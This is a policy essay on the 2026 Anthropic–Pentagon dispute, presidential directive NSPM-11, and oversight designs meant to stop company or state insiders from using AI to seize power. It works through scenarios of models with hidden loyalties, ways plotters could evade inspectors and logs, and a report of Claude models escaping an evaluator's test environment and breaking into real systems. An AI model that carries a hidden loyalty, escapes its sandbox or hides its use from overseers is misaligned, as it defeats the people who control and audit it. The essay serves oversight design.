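At a meeting on February 24, Hegseth gave the company three days to accept. If it refused, the Pentagon would designate it a supply-chain risk, a label it had mostly used for companies from rival countries such as China. The Pentagon might instead use the Defense Production Act to make Anthropic supply Claude without the restrictions. The threats are hard to reconcile, because the first implies that the company is a danger to national security and the second that it is essential to it.

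Amodei refused on February 26. The next afternoon, Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Hegseth barred defense contractors from doing any business with the company. On March 6 the Pentagon told its offices to remove Claude within 180 days, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026).

### Two courts, two answers

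The Pentagon had relied on two different laws, so on March 9 Anthropic sued in two courts. In San Francisco, Judge Lin ruled for the company on nearly every claim. The government's entire justification was a four-page memorandum, most of which depended on the assumption that Anthropic could access Claude after delivery. The government had since backed away from that assumption, because Anthropic has no such access.

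That left only distrust, which the government based largely on Anthropic's public criticism of its views. Lin ruled that punishing the company for that criticism violated the First Amendment, though she left the Pentagon free to choose another supplier. The government was expected to appeal, according to Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026).

Four weeks later, in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), the federal appeals court for the D.C. Circuit upheld the Pentagon's other designation by two votes to one. It applied the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, which covers the risk that someone may sabotage or otherwise manipulate a product to disrupt its use. The majority reasoned that the Pentagon could not be sure Claude would work when needed. Restrictions that Anthropic trains into Claude had more than once stopped it from doing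 tasks for government users, and the two sides had disagreed about whether the contract barred Claude from a military operation already under way overseas.

The majority also rejected the retaliation claim. In its view, the Pentagon had excluded Anthropic for refusing an essential contract term, not for its opinions. Anthropic's lawyer had argued that an agency that doesn't trust a model can stop buying it, a milder step that Congress requires agencies to consider first. The government's lawyer replied that the Pentagon had to act quickly and feared "new red lines", according to Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026).

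Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented over the Act's definition of a supply-chain risk (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). On October 13, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, which was still open in mid-November. A bipartisan group of 17 former officials backed the request, warning that the ruling would "threaten all defense contractors" (Vincent, 2026, *Former U.S. officials urge D.C. Circuit to reconsider decision in Anthropic-Pentagon fight*). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expects the full court to grant the request because it has reversed pro-executive rulings in three major cases since 2018.

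For now, the Pentagon is allowed to keep Claude out of its own systems and out of the work contractors do for it. Its attempt to cut Anthropic off from contractors' other business is unlawful unless a higher court overrules Judge Lin.

### What OpenAI and the NSA did

OpenAI and Elon Musk's company xAI accepted the Pentagon's terms. OpenAI announced its agreement within hours of Anthropic's deadline. The contract allowed use for all lawful purposes, but OpenAI said it also ruled out domestic mass surveillance and autonomous weapons, partly by referring to existing law and policy. After public criticism, OpenAI added wording against deliberate surveillance of Americans. A limit based on existing law and policy protects less than one the company sets itself, because the government can change its policies and its interpretation of the law.

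By the end of August, Pentagon staff could use ChatGPT and xAI's Grok alongside Google's Gemini on GenAI.mil (Vincent, 2026, *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal*). In September, the Pentagon expected to have moved all its classified work off Claude by October (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*).

The NSA belongs to the same department but kept its contract with Anthropic. In the podcast interview, Ball cited reports that the NSA had also honored both of Anthropic's restrictions. This weakens the government's claim that it feared sabotage, although the NSA may be better able to check a model than the rest of the department.

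A head of state planning a coup would particularly want the two forbidden uses, since they would let him watch a whole population and use force without soldiers. The officials gave ordinary military reasons, and no evidence has emerged that they planned anything illegitimate. But the dispute shows that the Pentagon could put heavy pressure on a company using only its buying power and a damaging label, without seeing the company's weights or training data. Refusing would have been much harder if the Pentagon could also have suspended engineers' clearances or held back Anthropic's next release. Still, Anthropic did refuse, and it remains one of the world's most valuable companies.

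### NSPM-11

On June 5 Trump extended the Pentagon's position to all the national security agencies. The White House's *Artificial Intelligence in the National Security Enterprise* (2026), known as NSPM-11, requires them to ensure, by contract or other means, that no company can disable, degrade or prevent the use of an AI system that American forces depend on. It also bars companies from materially changing such a system without the government's knowledge and approval.

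This rule would help against some company insiders. A chief executive could not switch off the army's models during a crisis or add a hidden loyalty in a later update, but the rule would not affect a loyalty planted before delivery. The rule would also stop a company from switching off a system that a president had turned against the public. Forethought counts technically enforced terms of service among the few safeguards that a plotter cannot remove alone, and NSPM-11 would probably rule out most such terms.

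Agencies must also end contracts, as far as the law allows, with companies that have "repeatedly demonstrated a pattern of conduct" inconsistent with the directive. This includes work those companies do as subcontractors. An agency head can grant a waiver for up to a year but must report it to two of the president's advisers within 30 days. Waivers could let one agency keep a supplier that another has dropped. The directive does not require anyone to tell Congress about waivers.

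The directive's accountability clause forbids the agencies from using AI to censor free speech, embed ideological bias or carry out "unauthorized or unlawful surveillance". Commanders and agency heads are responsible for compliance. The clause covers much of what Anthropic feared about surveillance, but the executive branch initially decides what is lawful, and the directive gives nobody a right to enforce it in court. The directive leaves autonomous weapons to an update of the Pentagon's rules, and other sensitive matters to a classified annex.

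Finally, the directive offers companies help with vetting staff, testing models for weaknesses and protecting data centers. This help is meant to stop theft and similar threats, including distillation attacks, in which a rival trains its own model on another model's answers. Companies can decline, but those that accept would get advice on which staff to trust from agencies that can also cancel their contracts.

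### Who should set the limits

Ball's main objection is to secrecy. He thinks a society handles a new technology better when many people can see it and argue about it. He estimates that about 20 officials, most of whom know little about AI, are improvising the rules for it in private. He warned that a government monopoly on frontier AI could have "very scary outcomes from a civil liberties perspective", whoever was president.

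In the same interview, Ball discussed his new job building an AI policy team at OpenAI. OpenAI would benefit from lighter government control, so he has an interest in the question. But he also wrote the administration's AI plan, so he is unlikely to be a partisan critic, and he praised the NSA's technical skill. His preferred remedy, giving many people access to AI, would do more to prevent exclusive access than to expose a model with a secret loyalty, and this is the larger gap in his position.

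The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, raised similar concerns in Congress the day before Trump signed NSPM-11. Guariglia (2026), in *Statement of Matthew Guariglia*, argued that people were once protected by the amount of work it took to follow one person. AI can now combine data from many sources with little effort. For example, it could infer that someone belongs to a particular mosque from their visits to its website and their phone's location during services. Guariglia also warned that when government secrecy is added to a company's trade secrets, courts and independent auditors cannot find mistakes.

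His third concern was that the NSA finds software flaws both to repair them and to exploit them. It kept one flaw for its own use and exploited it with a hacking tool called EternalBlue, which hostile actors later obtained and used. Its new role in judging AI models creates the same conflict, because it might want a model's hacking ability for itself.

The main reply is that a founder's control is less legitimate than an elected government's. Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to Trump that supported the Pentagon in court, criticized Judge Lin's ruling on these grounds in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (2026). He accepted that a company may criticize the government or decline its business, but argued that the military faces too much uncertainty if a vital supplier keeps control over lawful uses. Voters did not choose Amodei and cannot remove him,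 and a chief executive who can overrule the armed forces is close to the danger that oversight is supposed to prevent. Amodei accepted that the military, not private companies, makes military decisions.

This reply is convincing for ordinary military policy. It is much weaker when the elected leader is trying to seize power, because voters grant power for a limited time and under the law. A president who used AI to escape the next election would have no better claim to power than a company founder would. Guariglia proposes that Congress set the limits, which would take the decision away from both the company and the president. If Congress had banned mass surveillance with AI, "all lawful uses" would have been a much safer contract term.

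### What the agencies did before

The record of the intelligence agencies shows that officials may abuse their power when nobody outside can see what they do. The Church Committee of the 1970s found that the CIA had opened and photographed nearly 250,000 letters over 20 years. The FBI at one point kept a list of at least 26,000 people to round up in a national emergency. Every administration from Franklin Roosevelt's to Richard Nixon's let the agencies handle political intelligence. Lyndon Johnson, for example, had the FBI check the staff of Barry Goldwater, his opponent in the 1964 election.

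The closest precedent for a secret arrangement between security agencies and AI companies is the NSA's collection of telegrams. Between 1947 and 1975, three telegraph companies gave the NSA and its predecessors millions of private messages. Their customers did not know, and the companies had little reason to tell them. A company that holds sensitive information can therefore become a partner of the agency that might be expected to watch it.

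Congress created the secret court for spying cases, set up permanent intelligence committees, and limited FBI directors to a single ten-year term. Most of the intelligence agencies later got inspectors general. After the September 11 attacks, Congress added the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board to check whether counterterrorism programs respect Americans' rights.

The abuses discovered since then have mostly been smaller. In 2013 the NSA's inspector general reported 12 instances in the previous decade in which staff had deliberately misused surveillance, in some cases to spy on lovers. The FBI once searched a foreign intelligence database for more than 19,000 donors to a congressional campaign, according to a court opinion released in 2023.

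The NSA's bulk collection of Americans' phone records, which the contractor Edward Snowden exposed in 2013, was the exception in scale. The secret Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court had approved the program, and some members of Congress knew about it. The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board found no case in which it had made a concrete difference to an investigation of a threat to the United States, and Congress ended it in 2015. The reforms seem to work better against rogue employees than against a program that the president, the court and the committees have all accepted in secret.

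### The watchdogs since 2025

The watchdogs have become weaker since 2025. That January, Trump dismissed a group of inspectors general, including Robert Storch of the Defense Department, whose office investigates misconduct in the armed forces. Trump also removed the three Democratic members of the privacy board. That left the board with one member, two short of a quorum, so it could no longer issue official reports. In May, a judge ruled two of the removals unlawful, but an appeals court put the ruling on hold, and the board still lacked a quorum at the end of the year.

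In April 2025 Trump fired the NSA's director, General Timothy Haugh, after Laura Loomer, a far-right activist, accused him of disloyalty. His deputy also lost her post, and the agency's top lawyer was gone by the end of the summer. An acting director ran the NSA until Lieutenant General Joshua Rudd took over in 2026. Presidents have the right to choose the NSA's director, and the administration may have had good reasons it didn't make public. But Haugh's successors know how he lost his job, and the director's duties now include judging AI companies' models.

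Congress and the courts can still act. The intelligence committees have members from both parties, and Anthropic won a major ruling against the president. But Lin issued that ruling six months after Trump's order against the company, which would be too slow to stop a coup. It would be safer to let security agencies oversee AI companies if the agencies had stronger watchdogs than they do now.

### What rival security forces do to coups

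One way to protect against both company and state insiders is to divide power among bodies that can resist one another. Rulers have long created presidential guards, militias and armed police to counterbalance their armies. Jonathan Powell and Clayton Thyne counted 457 coup attempts worldwide between 1950 and 2010, of which 227 succeeded.

Erica De Bruin, a political scientist, studied the effect of such rival forces in *How to Prevent Coups d'État* (2020), using data on the security forces of 110 countries between 1960 and 2010. She found that coups are less likely to succeed when a ruler has forces outside the regular army, because those forces have reasons to resist. But creating a new rival force can anger the army and provoke a coup attempt. In Ghana, the officers who overthrew President Kwame Nkrumah in 1966 resented, among other things, the expansion of his own guard. Resistance from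 rival forces can also turn a quick coup into a civil war.

An invented example shows how these effects combine. Suppose a government has a 4 percent chance of a coup attempt each year, and half of all attempts succeed, so its yearly risk of losing power to a coup is 2 percent. A new guard angers the army, raising the chance of an attempt to 6 percent, but cuts the success rate to 30 percent. The yearly risk is then 1.8 percent, only slightly lower. If the army's anger fades and the chance of an attempt falls back to 4 percent, the risk drops to 1.2 percent.

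The comparison with AI oversight is loose, because most of these forces existed to protect rulers, including dictators. An NSA team inside an AI company might similarly make it harder for the company's chief executive to overthrow the president, but also make the president harder to remove. To protect against power grabs by either one, some of the overseers would have to be willing and able to resist the president. De Bruin's finding about provocation suggests that a chief executive already considering a power grab might act sooner if the government announced strict oversight a year in advance.

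### How much extra state risk is too much

The probabilities in this example are invented, because nobody knows how likely either kind of power grab is. Suppose that over the next ten years company insiders have a 4 percent chance of seizing power and state insiders have a 2 percent chance. Adding these small probabilities gives a total risk of about 6 percent. If oversight halves the company risk to 2 percent, it lowers the total as long as the state risk stays below 4 percent, double its original level.

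More generally, oversight is worthwhile if the proportional rise in state risk is smaller than the proportional fall in company risk times the ratio of company risk to state risk. The table applies this rule to four cases.

| Company risk before oversight | State risk before oversight | Fall in company risk | Largest acceptable rise in state risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4% | 2% | One half | From 2% to 4% |
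| 2% | 2% | One half | From 2% to 3% |
| 1% | 3% | One half | From 3% to 3.5% |
| 4% | 2% | One tenth | From 2% to 2.4% |

The result depends heavily on which insiders seem more dangerous without the oversight. Someone who thinks a president is three times as likely as a chief executive to seize power should accept very little extra state risk, even for oversight that works well. The last row is probably closest to the present American arrangements, because clearances and early access to models would rarely expose a plotting chief executive, so even a small increase in the government's power over the companies could outweigh the benefit. The table also treats takeovers by company and state insiders as equally bad, so a reader who thinks a state insider's takeover would be harder to reverse should accept even less extra state risk.

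Collusion worsens the result. Suppose there is also a 1 percent chance that a chief executive and senior officials seize power together, which brings the total risk before oversight to 7 percent. Oversight cuts the company risk from 4 to 2 percent and raises the state risk from 2 to 2.8 percent. Without collusion, oversight would reduce the total risk by 1.2 percentage points.

But some plotters whom oversight would have stopped might recruit the overseer instead. If this turns a quarter of the 2 points removed from the company risk into joint plots, the risk of a joint plot rises by 0.5 points. Regular contact between executives and officials might also lead to joint plots that would never have started without it, adding another 1 point. The risk of a joint plot is then 2.5 percent and the total risk is 7.3 percent, slightly higher than before oversight began.

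Adding a second overseer would help only if it were independent of the first. If each has a 10 percent chance of joining a plot, and their decisions are unrelated, the chance that both join is 1 percent. If a president who is part of the plot appoints both and can dismiss them, the chance could be many times higher.

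## Ways to give agencies information without control

The more an agency gains by overseeing a company, the greater the danger from state insiders. The designers of an oversight scheme can keep that gain small by letting officials learn what they need without letting them run the model, copy it or delay its release. But these officials could not stop a plot themselves. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) points out that independent evaluators of AI companies can inspect and warn but cannot stop anything. Under the measures below, a judge or the FBI would have to stop any plot that inspectors found.

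### An office that inspects models but does not use them

Executive Order 14409 gives the NSA's director a role in writing the classified hacking benchmark and the final say on which models pass it. In the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), Mingyan Liu, a policy fellow, criticizes combining these roles because no outside expert could catch a mistake. The director might label a harmless model dangerous, delaying its developer, or miss a dangerous one. Developers cannot see the benchmark, so they cannot check that the NSA treats rivals alike, and some may decide not to take part. Breaking Defense (2026) quotes Christopher Koopman of the Abundance Institute, who noted that a company that declines to join the program can still be labeled.

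The criticism is slightly too strong, since the Treasury and CISA also help write the benchmark. But the NSA still has a larger conflict of interest, because it wants to use the models it judges. A separate inspection office would have its own chief, budget, staff and computers. It would share findings with the agencies that use AI, but never a model, a password or a newly discovered way around a model's safeguards.

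Congress made a similar split in 1974, when it broke up the Atomic Energy Commission, which had both promoted and regulated nuclear power. The Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board, described in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025), comes even closer to having information without control. It oversees the Energy Department's nuclear weapons sites. The president appoints its five members with the Senate's consent, and no more than three may belong to one party. The department must give the board access to the sites and respond to its recommendations, but does not have to accept them.

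The main difficulty is staffing, because the NSA already employs many of the experts a new office would want. The office could borrow them, but they would take what they learned back to the NSA. Barring them from offensive hacking work for some years afterwards would help, though it would deter good candidates.

### Inspection on the company's premises

Inspectors could run their tests on the company's computers, in its building, and leave with written findings, so that the model's weights never leave the building. There is a precedent in a 1987 arms control treaty, which let American and Soviet inspectors watch the gate of a missile factory in the other country for up to 13 years and check what came out, without receiving the designs.

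Two AI companies now let private evaluators work inside them. In October 2026 Anthropic began giving a METR team employee-like access, according to its *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). The company says it cannot publish everything relevant to safety because some of it would help malicious people or is commercially sensitive, so it wants outsiders to read the evidence and publish their conclusions.

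OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors on November 16, and one of them, Apollo Research, is to place six people inside OpenAI for four months. Apollo's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) reports that the team may publicly explain the conditions and limits of its work. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026) welcomes the agreements but argues that they fall short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised in September.

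The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), signed by more than 100 researchers, practitioners and organization leaders, calls for evaluators to keep full editorial control and have no other significant business with the company. It also calls for companies to host several evaluating organizations, and for both sides to be open about the terms of access. Accenture, one of Anthropic's evaluators, may not meet the condition on other business, because it has a large commercial partnership with Anthropic. Government inspectors could work under the same conditions, with a legal right to stay.

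Working on site also avoids a problem that outside testing has already caused. Rosenbacke and colleagues report that Anthropic found four incidents in which Claude models reached the internet from an outside evaluator's test environment and broke into real organizations' systems. Anthropic then asked everyone who tests its unreleased models with reduced hacking safeguards to commit to a set of security practices, according to its *Improving our alignment and security efforts*.

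The private evaluators' task is too narrow for overseeing insiders. Apollo's team will look for models that subvert their developer's controls, but the hypothetical chief executive's model does what the developer's leader wants.

The company also owns the computers, so it could show inspectors a clean copy instead of the system it uses. The Huawei centre's staff had a similar problem, because they could not match the code they read to the code in use. O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development*, explore chips that could report how much computing power and what data a training run used, and could let outsiders test a model without direct access to its weights. But tampering, privacy, cost and long lead times remained open problems.

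### Access that expires and leaves a record

The June order already sets a time limit and terms for the government's early access. But its section on frontier models, as published in the Federal Register, gives inspectors general no role and requires no report to Congress. If an agency broke the terms, people outside the executive branch might never find out.

A stricter scheme would give each official a personal account that opens for a stated task and closes on a fixed date. The system would store every request and answer and keep a copy outside the agency. Forethought suggests that using a model without safeguards could require permission from several people, and these people could come from different chains of command.

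Forethought's *Policy ideas to ensure responsible government deployment of AI* proposes logging all government use of AI. The logs would count as federal records, so officials could not legally destroy them at will. Software would flag suspicious use to an oversight body, such as a court or a congressional committee. The Government Accountability Office would also get more capacity to audit AI in the security agencies.

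AI agents leave detailed records that make it easier to oversee the agencies using them, but companies can do little to help because government contracts often forbid them to keep any data. Unless the law requires a copy to be kept elsewhere, an agency would hold the only evidence of its own misconduct.

A complete log of an intelligence agency's work would also be one of the most sensitive files in government. Rosenbacke and colleagues suggest that officials be allowed to classify a record's contents but never the fact that it exists. If agencies had to publish the number of access sessions each month, a committee could compare that number with the logs it received and ask about any discrepancy.

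### Reports to several bodies at once

Forethought wants information too sensitive to publish to go to several groups, including executive officials, independent auditors and legislators from all major parties. Individual legislators now depend on a company's goodwill. In August 2026 Representative Greg Casar asked Anthropic for logs of cybersecurity incidents involving its models. Rep. Casar's office (2026) complained on September 2 that the company had not released the logs or fully answered most of his questions. Allied governments also depend on this goodwill. Semafor's *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (2026) reports that the company declined to submit its latest model to a leading British institute for testing.

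Suppose, for illustration, that each reader has a 1 percent chance of leaking a report. The chance of a leak is then about 8 percent with 8 readers and 33 percent with 40. Suppose also that each body that receives a serious warning has a 20 percent chance of burying it. If the recipients act independently, the chance that all of them bury it falls to 4 percent with two recipients and 0.8 percent with three. Most of the benefit therefore comes from the second and third recipients, and a few readers at each are enough. As with overseers, the benefit shrinks if one president can dismiss them all.

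Giving each recipient only the information it needs limits the damage from a leak. The leaders of both parties on the intelligence committees need to know who can use a model without safeguards and who approved an unusual project, but not the details of how the company trained the model.

### Research centers as assessors

Liu's main proposal is to give the testing to federally funded research and development centers, which universities or nonprofits typically run with government money. Candidates include MITRE, MIT Lincoln Laboratory and Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute. They already have secure buildings and staff with security clearances. Their contracts restrict outside work, so an AI developer could not influence them by offering them business.

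The agencies named in the June order would still write the benchmark. A developer would volunteer a model, and the Defense Department would assign it to a center. The center would test it on isolated computers, preserve the full logs, and send the department a classified report rating the model as over the threshold, under it, or undetermined. The NSA's director would then decide. Cloud services for federal agencies already go through a similar process, in which independent assessors test them and officials accept or reject the risk.

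The Federation of American Scientists proposal estimates a cost of roughly $30 million to $75 million in the first year and $20 million to $50 million a year after that. At 15 to 30 evaluations a year, the cost after the first year is between $0.7 million and $3.3 million per evaluation. The work would take 38 to 58 staff-years, less than 1 percent of the 6,053 that Congress lets the Defense Department assign to such centers.

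A director who overruled a center would leave a written record of the decision. But that record would go to the Defense Department, which funds the proposed centers and includes the NSA. One of the centers, part of the Institute for Defense Analyses, does much of its work for the NSA. Liu concedes that the centers are "not perfectly insulated".

A civilian sponsor would put more distance between tester and user. The Federation of American Scientists' *A National AI Laboratory to Support the Administration’s AI Agenda* proposes a civilian center under the Commerce Department. Liu rejected CAISI, which is already in that department, because its budget is small and the order keeps authority with the security agencies. Civilian status also does not guarantee independence. Tech Policy Press' *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order* describes the work of CAISI and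 its parent institute as "now being censored".

Under either sponsor, the benchmark would still measure hacking. To catch a company insider, the centers would also need the task of searching for hidden loyalties and the right to see the training data.

Liu also wants public criteria for the trusted partners who get models early. A partner would need a specific role in protecting critical infrastructure, adequate security, and logs of its use of the models. It could not be chosen for its commercial relationship with the developer. The criteria would make favoritism harder, at an estimated one-time cost of $2.5 million.

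### Several suppliers for the armed forces

Buying AI from several developers limits the damage from a secret loyalty planted in one developer's models. Forethought warns that having several makers of military robots is not enough if they all use one developer's AI to design or pilot their machines, so several developers have to supply that AI too. The Pentagon already offers three companies' models on GenAI.mil, though staff may mostly pick the best one. Using several suppliers requires extra security reviews and some reliance on weaker models.

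If four developers had equal shares of the military's AI systems, one disloyal developer would control a quarter of them. Davidson thought a tenth could be enough for a coup if the rest did nothing. Using several developers therefore protects a country only if the other systems, or the soldiers beside them, would resist. Forethought also proposes a remote off-switch that people control and that does not rely on the AI's judgment. Whoever held it could also switch off forces defending the government, so requiring several people to use it together would be safer.

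The six measures help with different tests, and some are much easier to undo than others.

| Measure | Tests it helps | How someone could undo it |
|---|---|---|
| Separate inspection office | Cannot use the capability itself | A president could merge it into another agency if an executive order created it, or leave its posts empty if a statute did. |
| Inspection on site | Sees internal use; can detect a hidden loyalty; cannot use the capability itself | A company could end a voluntary arrangement, or officials could demand a copy by citing an emergency. |
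| Expiring, logged access | Cannot use the capability itself | An agency could keep renewing its access, or move the work into a secret program with few readers. |
| Reports to several bodies | Reaches the top leaders; can act in time | An administration could withhold the reports, as it did at first with the 2019 complaint about Ukraine. |
| Research centers | Has sources the company does not control; can detect a hidden loyalty, if they get the data | The Defense Department could stop assigning them models. |
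| Several suppliers | Has sources the company does not control, because rival models can check one another | Officials could give most orders to one company, or its rivals could fall behind. |

### If the government builds the AI itself

These measures assume that private companies build the models. If a government took over development, its project would need similar protection. Besides oversight by legislators, courts and allies, Forethought's list for such a project includes formal rules that the AI must follow the law and must not serve any person's or party's political gain. Different teams of people would control different stages of development, even after AI did most of the work, and several people would review all the code. A designated team would try to plant a secret loyalty and to gain access to a model without safeguards, to test whether anyone noticed.

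For military systems, Forethought suggests that each officer command only a small group of autonomous weapons, or that several people approve orders to a large group, perhaps with a court able to veto unlawful orders. More tentatively, it suggests banning these weapons from firing on the country's own citizens. Its later policy paper recommends preparing a template for such projects in advance, because governments tend to design them in a crisis, using whatever plan is at hand. The template would include governing boards that represent several interests, outside audits, and sunset clauses, which end a power on a set date unless lawmakers renew it.

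Hastings-Woodhouse also plans for a centralized American project, but mainly fears that people will lose control of the AI. She proposes a civilian board of technical experts with legal authority from Congress. A supermajority of the board would have to approve each model before training, after the main phase of training, before internal use, and before anyone gave the model wider permissions. Any technical employee could halt a training run immediately, but increasingly senior people would have to approve extending the halt. Employees who disagreed with a decision could remain anonymous by having a colleague argue their case.

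Requiring approval before internal use would fill the largest gap in the June order. But the board would judge whether a model is technically safe, and a model loyal to the project's director might pass. Hastings-Woodhouse briefly considers an attempted power grab inside the project, which she thinks may require an emergency shutdown or military intervention. Her paper otherwise leaves concentration of power out of scope. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes a joint project with American allies, concedes that it would concentrate power, and relies on Congress and the courts to prevent misuse.

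Her early checkpoints and Forethought's division of command would work well together. Neither source explains who would order the military to intervene if the president were the plotter.

### Leaks, delay and a determined president

Sharing information with more people makes leaks more likely, and a foreign spy service needs only one careless recipient, though a country can recover from a leak more easily than from a coup. Sharing the least dangerous information most widely would reduce this risk. For example, a leaked list of people who can use a model without safeguards would embarrass the company but would not help anyone copy the model. Forethought accepts that governments should not share military capabilities widely, but still wants several government bodies to oversee them.

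More approvals also mean delay. The think tank CNAS (2026) called the June order's division of work among three agencies a "three-headed hydra", and this design divides the work further. If five companies each released a model every 49 days, the pace R&D World cited for leading labs, they would release about 37 a year. That is more than the 15 to 30 evaluations the research centers would start with, although not every release would need one.

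The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) discusses a framework that requires CAISI to evaluate models before release but lets a developer go ahead if CAISI misses the deadline. The requirement has little effect unless CAISI has enough staff to meet its deadlines. The institute thinks that, with only about five leading labs to assess, government assessors could be faster and more independent than a new private assessment industry.

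Much of the delay disappears if inspectors have read-only access, because a company can keep working during the inspection and a report can reach three bodies on the same day. Several signatures are necessary only when a dangerous capability is transferred. In an emergency, an agency could get access immediately but lose it after a few days unless the second signer agreed.

A determined president could dismantle most of the design, starting with executive orders and departmental rules. Forethought notes that only a Defense Department directive governs autonomous weapons, which the department could rescind at any time. Forethought suggests putting rules into the annual defense and intelligence bills, which Congress has to pass. A statute can still fail if nobody enforces it, as the privacy board's lack of a quorum shows.

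Forethought replies that removing safeguards would hurt other powerful people, who could resist, and that even leaders benefit from rules that protect them from the next plotter. The unlawful dismissals of inspectors general in 2025, which the court did not reverse, suggest that this reply is too optimistic.

A better protection might be a law that ends all of an agency's access to a company's models whenever the inspection office has no chief or the inspector general's post is vacant. A president who fired either official would then lose access. The president might ignore the law, but the company would have a legal reason to refuse, and its employees would know something was wrong.

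### The worked case with the chief executive as culprit

Suppose Congress had enacted all these measures, including required approval before internal use, by the time the hypothetical chief executive began to plant a loyalty. The table shows who could notice at each stage.

| Stage | Who could notice | What could still hide the plot |
|---|---|---|
| Weeks 1 to 10: AI agents write the poisoned data | The employee who must approve changes to training data, then the inspectors on site | Harmless-looking data, or a project on computers that the company does not list |
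| Week 11: internal use begins | The research center's testers, who examine the model and its data before approval | A loyalty that appears only in a constitutional crisis |
| Weeks 11 to 27: the model helps to build its successor | Inspectors, who read the logs of the twelve people with unguarded access | Ordinary-looking work on the next model |
| Week 28: the sale | The defense agency, which can use rival models to check its answers | Good behavior until the plot is ready |

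The best chance comes in the first ten weeks. A chief executive who needs another person's approval has to deceive or recruit that person, and either way creates a possible witness. If the inspectors find the conversations in week 3 and ask which model they are for, the written answer goes to an inspector general and to committee leaders from both parties. If that answer is false, the FBI has evidence of a crime almost six months before the sale.

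The inspectors cannot stop the training themselves. If the chief executive honestly describes the project as research, agents may lack grounds for a warrant, and the plot could continue until the approval in week 11. The inspectors would also miss a loyalty that the chief executive planted before they arrived, unless they tested the older models too.

### The worked case with an agency head as culprit

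Suppose the company's leaders are honest, and the head of the defense agency that bought the model wants to read opposition leaders' private messages before an election. The agency lawfully uses a version of the model with fewer safeguards to break into foreign networks.

| Stage | Who could notice | What could still hide the plot |
|---|---|---|
| The agency head asks the inspectors for an unguarded copy | The inspection office, which has no copy to give and records the request | A plausible story about an urgent foreign threat |
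| Staff turn the agency's own version on Americans | The second official who must approve the task, then the court or committee that receives automatic flags | A false foreign label on the targets, or a loyal second official |
| The agency head moves the work into a secret program without logs | Committee staff, who see fewer logs than the published count of sessions | A false count |
| The agency head has the inspector general fired | Opposition committee leaders, who hold copies of earlier reports, and the company, because access should now end | A presidential order to continue, which the company obeys |

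The first stage would probably fail, because the inspectors have nothing to hand over. The second stage is much more dangerous. Separating inspection from use does not affect models that agencies buy, and some of these already run on classified networks where the developer cannot see what they do. The only remaining safeguards would be the second approver and the outside copy of the logs. An agency could also download a freely available model and modify it without any company's help.

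Timing would also favor the agency head. If staff began the surveillance three weeks before the election, a flag might reach a committee within a day. The committee could not make arrests, but it could make the matter public or ask a judge to intervene. If the president supported the plan, the attorney general might refuse to prosecute, and the White House could claim that the surveillance was lawful.

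A joint plot by the chief executive and the agency head would remove more of these checks. The chief executive could supply a version that does not log its use, and the agency head could tell the inspectors that the missing records were classified. The people most likely to expose the plot would be an engineer who had to build that version and, if the engineer could reach them, the opposition's committee leaders.
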